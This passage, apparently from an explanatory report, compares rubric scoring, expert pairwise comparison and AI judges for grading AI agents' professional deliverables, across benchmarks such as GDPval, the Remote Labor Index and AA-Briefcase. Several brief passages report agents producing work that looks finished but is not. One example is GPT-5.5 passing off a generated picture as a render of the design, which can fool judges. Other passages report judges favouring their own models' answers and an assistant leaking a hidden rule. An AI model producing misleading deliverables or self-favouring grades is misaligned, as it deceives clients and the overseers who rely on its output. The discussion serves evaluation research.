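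A study comparing the two methods needs some other way to decide which memo is better. Using expert preference would make pairwise comparison win by definition, and using rubric points would do the same for rubrics. Yang and colleagues avoided this by setting the quality in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each deliverable at one of three levels, excellent, good or intermediate. The prompt set the level for six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience thought the resulting differences were realistic for junior lawyers' work.

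The 51 lawyers who judged the work had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer got one deliverable from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

Pairwise comparison identified the higher-quality deliverable 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores ranked it first 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half, which is only slightly better than chance. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric score.

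The difference looks much larger when the researchers combine all the lawyers' judgements on a task to rank the three levels. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is an exact match and 0 means no relationship.

| Levels compared | Tasks where pairwise choices got the order right | Tasks where rubric scores got it right |
|---|---|---|
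| Good and intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Excellent and good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Excellent and intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Combining many judgements explains how 66.9% accuracy on individual choices becomes 0.908. There were about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If each choice is right 66.9% of the time and the choices are independent, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time.

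The item marks show why the rubrics did so badly. When Yang and colleagues compared marks on the same item for deliverables at different quality levels, about three-quarters were ties. Between excellent and intermediate work, the excellent deliverable got more points 14.1% of the time and fewer points 10.5% of the time. Easy items that everyone met don't alone explain this, because the total scores weren't all bunched near the maximum. The scores varied, but with little relation to the intended quality. Removing the penalties barely helped.

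### How much of the lead was length?

The correlations need careful interpretation because, with three levels and no ties, a task's rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. The comparisons' average of 0.908 is about what the lawyers would get by ranking 24 or 25 of the 30 tasks perfectly and swapping two neighbouring levels in the rest. The average of 30 random rankings would fall between −0.25 and 0.25 about 95% of the time, so the rubrics' 0.150 could easily be chance. The win rates are a better guide to how reliable one lawyer's judgement is. Comparisons had a win rate about 13 percentage points higher than rubrics, with a 95% interval from 7 to 19.

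A bigger problem is that the better deliverables were also longer. The excellent ones typically had about twice as many words as the intermediate ones. Always picking the longer deliverable would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. The lawyers matched it 66.9% of the time, so they clearly weren't judging by length alone, but length could still have influenced them.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept the excellent deliverable and had Claude write a longer version of the weaker one. Twelve of the original lawyers then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons. They preferred the excellent deliverable 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

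A simple model splits the original preference into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that doesn't. It assumes that being longer helps the excellent deliverable exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives $L$ = 13.3 points and $Q$ = 7.0 points. The original advantage over chance was 20.3 points, so about 66% of it was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 44% to 94%.

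By the model's estimate, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent deliverable about 57% of the time if the two had been equally long, which isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%. But the follow-up included only comparisons, so it's hard to know how the rubrics would have scored the lengthened work. They might have done worse too, because a longer memo has more chances to mention something on a rubric's list.

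Preferring the longer memo isn't necessarily a bias, either. A memo that covers more exceptions will usually be longer, and the client may need those exceptions. Lengthening the weaker memo may also have improved it. The experiment can't show whether a lawyer who chose the longer memo valued the extra analysis or was impressed by the extra pages.

The speed of the comparisons makes the second possibility more worrying. Half of them took less than two minutes, which isn't long to read two pieces of legal analysis and the request. Lawyers who took longer than the median chose the higher-quality deliverable 70.8% of the time, compared with 64.9% for faster ones. Evaluators who want careful verdicts may therefore save less time.

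The most experienced lawyers also agreed least with the intended order. Those with at least 20 years in practice picked the deliverable intended to be better only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this may be noise. If the gap is real, senior lawyers may pay less attention to length, or they may not share the prompt's standard of excellence.

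The prompt also raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real legal work is more uneven. For example, a memo might be thorough but imprecise. In a further test, which involved no lawyers, GPT-5.4 judged deliverables with mixed strengths and still did better with comparisons than with rubrics, by about 13 percentage points.

Finally, the rubrics may just have been weak. They averaged about 13 items, compared with 150 in BankerToolBench, where scores agreed with bankers' preferences 76% to 98% of the time, depending on how closely matched the agents were. Yang and colleagues checked five of the legal rubrics and found that 80% of the items concerned one of the six qualities, but most of those were about completeness, so the rubrics gave little credit for nuance or judgement. The researchers published the deliverables, so anyone can now try a better rubric on them. Until somebody does,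 the study is stronger evidence against these 30 rubrics than against rubrics in general.

### Too many pairs

Comparisons were faster partly because there were only three deliverables per task. Comparing all three pairs at the median speed takes just under six minutes, and scoring all three with a rubric takes about 14. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of deliverables. Six deliverables form 15 pairs, and at the same speeds both methods take about 28 minutes. With ten deliverables, comparing every pair takes 86 minutes and scoring takes 47. (This leaves out the time to write the rubric, which can be considerable.)

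Evaluators rarely need to compare every pair, since a few comparisons for each deliverable can produce a reasonable ranking. Pollitt's adaptive method tries to save more time by pairing work that seems similar in quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one adds very little information.

This saving can make a ranking look more reliable than it is. Education researchers often judge a ranking's reliability by a statistic that is high when the spread of the estimated scores is large relative to their uncertainty. In 2015 the assessment researcher Tom Bramley used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can inflate this statistic, which could be high even when the simulated judges chose at random.

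Suppose an average essay wins its first two comparisons by luck. The software then pairs it with other essays that look strong. Some of those were lucky too, and the essay is rarely compared with the ordinary essays that would bring its score back down. The resulting spread of scores is wide partly because of how the software chose the pairs.

An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the pairs at random, or check for it by having a second group of judges rank the same work independently. If the two rankings agree, the order probably isn't a result of how the pairs were chosen. AI leaderboards that mostly match models with similar ratings need the same check.

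As with rubrics, agreement between judges doesn't prove that their rankings reflect quality. Two groups of lawyers could produce identical rankings because both prefer longer memos. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers' choices for the same task and pair of levels 66.2% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably arose because most lawyers saw different versions of the work.

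### GDPval compares agents with professionals

GDPval solves the problem of the missing pass mark by comparing each agent's deliverable with a professional's. The professionals, who averaged 14 years' experience, based the tasks on their own jobs and supplied both the request and the finished work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results come from 220 of them, five for each occupation.

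Experts from the same occupation ranked the unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts at each task from each model, and three experts graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. Experts could sometimes guess which work was the AI's because, for example, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

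According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the experts in GDPval used detailed rubrics to decide which deliverable was better. If so, GDPval's results can't show how well experts compare work without rubrics.

In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues later updated the top result to about 74% in a 2026 conference poster. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

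"Wins or ties" is a slightly generous measure. If two equally good professionals competed and $t$ of their comparisons were ties, each would win or tie a share of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{2}$$

If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons and ties counted for both, each would score 60%, so the score that represents equality with a human could be somewhat above 50%. A score of 84.9% is higher than that unless about 70% of comparisons are ties.

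Losing to a professional also doesn't make work unusable. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to other experts, who sorted them by how bad they were:

| Second expert's verdict | Share of GPT-5's losses |
|---|---|
| Acceptable, but the human's was better | about 48% |
| Bad, not fit for use | about 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis | about 3% |
| The model's was actually better | about 23% |

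GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but if the sample is typical, only about 18% of all its deliverables both lost and were bad or catastrophic. A buyer who read its 39% win rate as the share of usable work would therefore be far too pessimistic. A win doesn't guarantee that the work is usable, though, because the professional's deliverable may also have had a serious fault.

The last row of the table shows how uncertain a single comparison is. Nearly a quarter of the time, a second expert thought the first had picked the wrong winner. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time overall, so it helps to have nine comparisons per task.

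Presentation affects the results. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, whereas Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, especially their layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The new prompt got rid of black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs. An employer would care about those squares too, so counting them against GPT-5 isn't necessarily a bias. But a win rate alone doesn't show whether an agent improved its calculations or just its page layout.

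A win rate can at least help to estimate whether using an agent saves time. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if the model's work is worse than a human's. The expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ the review time, $w$ the win rate and $H$ the time a human needs. On average, a human needed 404 minutes and a review took 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expert would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. At GPT-5.5's 84.9%, with the same review time, the expert would be more than twice as fast.

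The formula is too pessimistic because it requires the expert to redo acceptable work if it is worse than the human's. But it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the review misses, which makes it too optimistic about those cases.

These comparisons are also expensive. Nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks makes 1,980 per model, and a first review cost an average of $86 in an expert's time. If every comparison cost that much, grading one model would cost about $170,000. The real cost may be lower, because an expert could rank several deliverables at once and would be faster the second time. It would still be much more than the roughly $5,500 estimated to grade one agent on the Remote Labor Index.

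### Why 47.6% on one test and 2.5% on the other?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, published within about a month of each other in autumn 2025, both had people compare an agent's work with a professional's. The best agent on GDPval matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time, while the best agent on the index did so 2.5% of the time.

The grading rules differ in ways that probably lower the index's results. Its evaluators knew which deliverable came from the AI, and a deliverable needed two of three votes to count as a success. But the vote rule can't explain most of the gap, because the index's average rate at launch would probably have stayed at 10% or below even if one vote had been enough.

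The tasks differ much more. GDPval's requests spell out what the expert wants, and graders called 89% of the public ones well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the hardest work for agents, namely tasks that need proprietary software, a lot of tacit knowledge or conversations with other people. The index includes 3D models and animation, which often need proprietary software, and leaves out most writing, which is some of the easiest work for agents.

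Patwardhan and colleagues also cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. A real client's first email may be more like the shortened requests.

The length of the work seems to matter less. The median task took a professional 5 hours in GDPval's public set and 11.5 hours in the index, but agents on the index were no less likely to succeed at longer projects.

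So the choice of tasks seems to matter at least as much as the choice of grading method. The index's evaluators could easily check this by grading a few dozen GDPval deliverables under their own rules. Until they do, anyone who wants to know whether an agent can draw floor plans should give little weight to a high GDPval score, even though the comparisons behind it were careful.

### AA-Briefcase combines the methods

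A comparison can be a poor way to check facts. If two consultants' reports give different figures for a company's lost customers, a judge may prefer the better-written report without finding out which figure is right. A rubric item can state the right figure.

AA-Briefcase uses both per-item rubrics and pairwise comparison. It has 91 tasks from four simulated office projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey helped develop the tasks over several months. For each task, an agent has to find what it needs in hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other. The whole collection includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages.

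Yes-or-no items check whether the agent followed the instructions, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Two pairwise comparisons then cover the quality of the analysis and the quality of the presentation. AI judges do all the grading, so the results also depend on how well those judges match human experts.

At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined rating, but *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it met all the items on only 3% of tasks, about three of the 91. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half the items. A leaderboard based only on comparisons would have shown Fable 5 in first place but not how much it still got wrong.

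Checking individual items also exposed work that looked better than it was. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest presentation rating of any model but met only 42% of the items, compared with 56% for Fable 5. Someone who judged the files mainly by how they looked would therefore have chosen the model that got more of the facts and requirements wrong. Fable 5 also led Sol by 172 points in analytical quality, which means it should win about 73% of their comparisons on that measure.

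The combined rating hides some of this again. Artificial Analysis converts rubric results into artificial matches between models and combines these with the real comparisons, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A fixed rule, not a judge, decides each artificial match. A deliverable that meets 30% of the items would presumably beat one that meets 25%, just as one that meets 95% would beat one that meets 90%. The conversion keeps the agents' order but loses how close they are to finished work.

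A combined rating, like a weighted rubric score, also lets strengths offset faults. Excellent slides can make up for some wrong figures. The item results and the two comparison ratings are more useful when reported separately, especially to a client who can fix the slides but wouldn't notice errors in the figures.

On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 1,811 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,796. Under the standard Elo formula, a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, and each rating is uncertain by around 10 points, so the two are practically tied. Ratings are scaled so that GPT-5.5 at medium effort has 1,000 points. Sonnet 5.5 is evidently far better than that model, but it could have the same 811-point lead whether it met every rubric item on 10% of tasks or on 60%.

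Another way to combine the methods is to give judges a rubric as a guide while they compare, as Yang and colleagues suggest. Axios describes a similar approach for GDPval. The rubric would help judges catch faults that experts forget to look for, like the missing formulas that bankers overlooked in BankerToolBench. But judges might concentrate on the listed items and miss some of the omissions that comparison is supposed to catch. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the rubric to only half the judges.

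For a merger model, a program could first reject workbooks that fail a few critical items. Bankers could then compare each remaining workbook with a colleague's model, without knowing which was which, and pick the better one. They could also say whether they would send it to a client, since even the better of two workbooks may not be good enough.

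## Can AI judges replace the experts?

Human grading is slow, even when a rubric divides the work into small steps. In Peng and colleagues' study, two groups of people each marked 2,458 rubric items, which took about 500 hours of skilled work, or roughly six minutes per mark. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks that involve blueprints, X-rays, maps and other visual material. Its rubrics have 14,284 items, so at that rate people would need over 1,400 hours to grade one model once.

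Rubrics are popular largely because an AI judge can mark each item in place of an expert. If AI judges can't do this reliably, a rubric loses its main advantage over asking an expert. Evaluators would also have much less reason to write rubrics if AI judges could give reliable overall verdicts.

### A judge that opens the files

The simplest AI judge reads a deliverable once and gives a verdict. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a more capable kind that uses tools to gather evidence, for example by opening a file, and bases its verdict on what it finds.

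The Center for AI Safety built a judge of this kind for the Remote Labor Index. It was a frontier agent that opened both the agent's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether the client would accept the agent's work. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of the deliverables from four older agents, so the Center set the judge's threshold for acceptance to match that rate. It then used the same threshold on two newer models that the judge had never seen:

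| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates.

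The judge still ranked the models in largely the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and it placed both new models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, well above the older ones. However, it accepted only two more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while people accepted five more.

The bathroom picture that GPT-5.5 made with an image generator shows how a judge can be fooled. The client had asked for photorealistic renders. A render normally shows the actual design because software calculates it from a 3D model, but this picture did not show the actual design.

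A judge that looked only at the picture would wrongly mark "includes a photorealistic render of the new bathroom" as met. To catch the error, it would have to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture. The Center argues that AI judges therefore share the weaknesses of the agents they grade, since both have trouble operating professional software. It doesn't say whether its judge accepted this deliverable.

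### Right order, wrong level

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a general version of the formula used earlier for BankerToolBench's judge. If a share $\theta$ of an agent's work is acceptable, and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the acceptable work and a share $b$ of the rest, it will on average report an acceptance rate of

$$a\theta + b(1-\theta)$$

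If $a$ is larger than $b$ and both are the same for every agent, a better agent always gets a higher score, but the scores themselves can be far off. When nearly all the work is bad, even a small $b$ produces more false acceptances than there are real successes.

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) provide realistic values for $a$ and $b$. They recorded people doing computer tasks in office, design and other software, then asked AI judges whether each recording fulfilled an instruction. In half of the original pairings, they replaced the instruction with one written for a closely related task. In one recording, for instance, a logo had a pentagon where the instruction asked for a triangle, and everything after that went smoothly.

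The best judge on the hard cases was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording. It accepted 71.8% of the correct recordings and 10% of the incorrect ones. With those error rates, it would report the following for three of the record automation rates on the Remote Labor Index:

| True rate | Rate the judge would report |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 11.5% |
| 15.8% | 19.8% |
| 41.3% | 35.5% |

The order is correct and every level is wrong. A sixteenfold improvement would look like a threefold one. (These are error rates on deliberately hard cases, so a judge would probably do better on an ordinary mix. On the easier set, the same judge's average accuracy on correct and incorrect recordings was 92.6%, up from 80.9%.)

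Fixed error rates can't explain the Center's result, though. Its threshold made false acceptances and false rejections cancel out when 3.3% of the work was acceptable. With fixed error rates, the judge would have reported at most 6.25% for GPT-5.5, because the formula shrinks differences between agents. It reported 17.9%, so it must have been more lenient with GPT-5.5 than with the older agents. It accepted at least 28 of the 225 GPT-5.5 deliverables that people rejected, or 12%. For the older agents, that share was at most about 3.4%.

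The most likely reason is that the newer models' failures look more like finished work. The Center's setup may also have contributed. An AI critic sent the newer models' deliverables back for revision, which would have removed many of the faults an AI can see and left more of those an AI judge is likely to miss.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns about this kind of change. An evaluator can estimate $a$ and $b$ from a sample that people have also graded, then correct the judge's score:

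$$\theta = \frac{\text{reported rate} - b}{a - b}$$

But if the evaluator measures the error rates on one model and reuses them for another, the correction can make things worse. In a test with biology exam questions, one judge's $a$ exceeded its $b$ by 38 percentage points for one model's answers and by only 9 for another's. Using the same correction for both models can even make the worse one appear better with high confidence.

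The safe approach is to have people grade some of each new model's work, which reduces the saving. Lee and colleagues calculate that an evaluator may need about 200 human-graded examples to get a 95% interval less than ten percentage points wide. That assumes a fairly poor judge, one that accepts 30% of bad work and rejects 10% of good work. The Remote Labor Index has only 240 projects, so with such a judge people might as well grade all of them.

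### Marking single items

AI judges do much better when they only have to decide whether a deliverable meets one clearly written item. On research reports, Peng and colleagues' best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet items) of 94.7%, and the human annotators averaged 94.5%. On logs of coding agents' work, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the humans 90.5%. The logs were about seven times as long as the reports, and the evidence in them was scattered across many steps.

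The judges mainly erred by accepting partial evidence as enough or by adding requirements that the item didn't contain. In one case, one item required that the assistant not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant correctly refused to hand over a secret key, but it quoted a hidden rule to explain why. The judge gave it credit for the refusal and missed the leak.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 16% on reports and 21% on coding logs. A panel of different models might therefore do better than any one of them, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by the same model. Repeated votes can't fix a mistake that a model makes every time, and they hardly helped after the first three to five.

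Newer judges also look inside the files. Singh and colleagues' judge, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, views rendered pages and runs code to check things like spreadsheet formulas. Three experts graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks. The judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of marks, while the experts agreed with one another on 99.8%.

High agreement can hide a lenient judge when most items are met. *VADE* (2026) reports that an AI judge and human reviewers agreed on 96.7% of 632 items from finance and law answers. But the reviewers failed only 51 of those items, and the judge passed 13 of the 51. The same pattern appears in Poeltl and colleagues' financial workbooks and in BankerToolBench:

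| Work | Overall agreement | Unmet items the judge passed | Met items the judge failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench deliverables | 88.2% | 18.6% | 6.7% |
| Finance and law answers | 96.7% | 25% | 1.4% |
| Financial workbooks | 96.4% | 11.1% | 1.8% |
| Visual professional tasks | 96.2% | 7.1% | 2.1% |

All four judges were more likely to miss a fault than to report one that wasn't there. Real faults also seem harder to spot than planted ones. When Poeltl and colleagues deliberately damaged sound workbooks, their judge missed 3.4% of the violations, compared with 11.1% in agents' actual work. An evaluator who tests a judge only on planted errors will probably trust it too much.

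For an average rubric score, errors at the rate Singh and colleagues measured hardly matter. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% on their benchmark. If the error rates in the table apply to all the items, its true score was about 72.9%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at that level. (The experts checked only the more heavily weighted items, so the rates may differ for minor formatting.)

An all-items pass is less reliable. *VADE* uses one, and the judge and the reviewers agreed on only 49 of the 60 whole answers (81.7%), even though the judge passed 30 and the reviewers passed 29. Singh and colleagues don't report an all-items pass because, with more than 70 items per task, they consider it too easily changed by one minor miss or wrong mark.

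Their experts' near-perfect agreement also shows how little expertise the marking required. Each item states the expected value or property, so its author had already made the difficult decisions. An AI judge that marks such items perfectly can replace the experts as markers, but it will still miss everything the rubric omits.

### Choosing the better deliverable

Pairwise comparison relies more on the judge than a rubric does, because the judge has no list of what to look for. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons as GDPval's experts. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8%.

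That five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader could score at least 50% by calling every comparison a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues give half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The experts scored 20.8 points above 50% and the automated grader 15.7 points above it, about three-quarters as much.

The grader was less accurate on work from OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to models' known tendency to favour their own answers. The grader couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 public tasks, and the agreement figure excludes them. Some needed the internet or a programming language other than Python. The grader also had trouble with sounds other than speech, and missing fonts could make a document look different to the grader than to a client. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and call the grader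 "not a full substitute".

This grader dates from 2025, but there is little evidence on how well newer ones do the same task. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, compare GDPval deliverables using a rubric. The model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

### Should the judge get the whole rubric at once?

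At the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways to have a language model grade written work:

- put the whole rubric in one prompt and ask for a score
- have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first
- ask about each item separately and add up the answers
- have a model split the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria
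- let software adjust the prompt automatically to reduce errors on artificial examples

The undivided rubric did best overall. The table gives GPT-4.1's average error as a share of the scoring scale. "Split rubric" means separate items for the biology answers and agent logs, and weighted criteria for the other two:

| Material | Whole rubric in one prompt | Split rubric |
|---|---|---|
| School students' essays | 13.4% | 13.6% |
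| Answers to biology questions | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Chatbots' responses to harmful requests | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| Logs of agents trying to order DNA | 3.8% | 8.6% |

The differences for essays and biology are small enough to be due to chance. Smaller models often did better on the biology questions when they graded each item separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, perhaps because it had trouble applying many criteria at once.

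The undivided prompt still contained the rubric, which for biology included a list of up to 22 items. Dev and colleagues compared only ways of giving a rubric to a model, so their result doesn't show that holistic judgement works better than rubrics. Their headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points is over older or smaller AI graders, not over the other four methods.

The result probably doesn't apply to work with many files. All the material was text, so no judge had to open a workbook, look at a drawing or check whether two files were consistent. The models were also old, and Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

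Other evidence on longer work is mixed. When Peng and colleagues asked for four or five marks at once on a coding log, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, it made little difference. Yet Singh and colleagues' judge marks all of a task's items, about 71 on average, in one session and does well. It can go back to the files for each item, which may matter more than how many items it gets at once. None of these studies tested both approaches on the same workbooks or 3D models.

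### What AI judges are good for

Cost is the strongest argument for AI judges. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost over a thousand times less than human graders without specialist training. It was also slightly more accurate than three such graders on the essays, and about as accurate as another three on biology. But the graders were administrative and research assistants, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can replace a biologist.

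AI judges are fairly consistent too. When Poeltl and colleagues had their judge grade 90 workbooks three times each, a workbook's score typically varied by about three points out of 100. Only 1.5% of pairs of gradings disagreed about whether the workbook passed, although disagreement is less likely anyway when few workbooks pass. A consistent judge can still be wrong. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), an AI judge's scores were on average 6.4 percentage points higher than those of human graders.

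A steady bias does little harm when a developer only wants to know whether this week's agent is better than last week's. Poeltl and colleagues used a stronger judge, Fable 5.1, to regrade 303 workbooks from three agents. Its scores were 1.9 points lower on average, but the agents stayed in the same order. It also showed no sign of favouring the agent that ran on Fable 5.1. The GPT-6 Astra agent led that agent by 11.3 points under the original judge, which runs on an OpenAI model, and by 11.6 under Fable 5.1.

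To decide whether work is acceptable, an evaluator could filter deliverables with an AI judge and have people check the ones it accepts. The Center's judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects. At 11.4 minutes per evaluation, having three people check each of those would take about 25 person-hours, compared with 137 for all 240. This works only if the judge rarely rejects good work. The Center doesn't report how many of the 15 projects that people accepted were among the judge's 43, so evaluators would also need to check a sample of the rejections.
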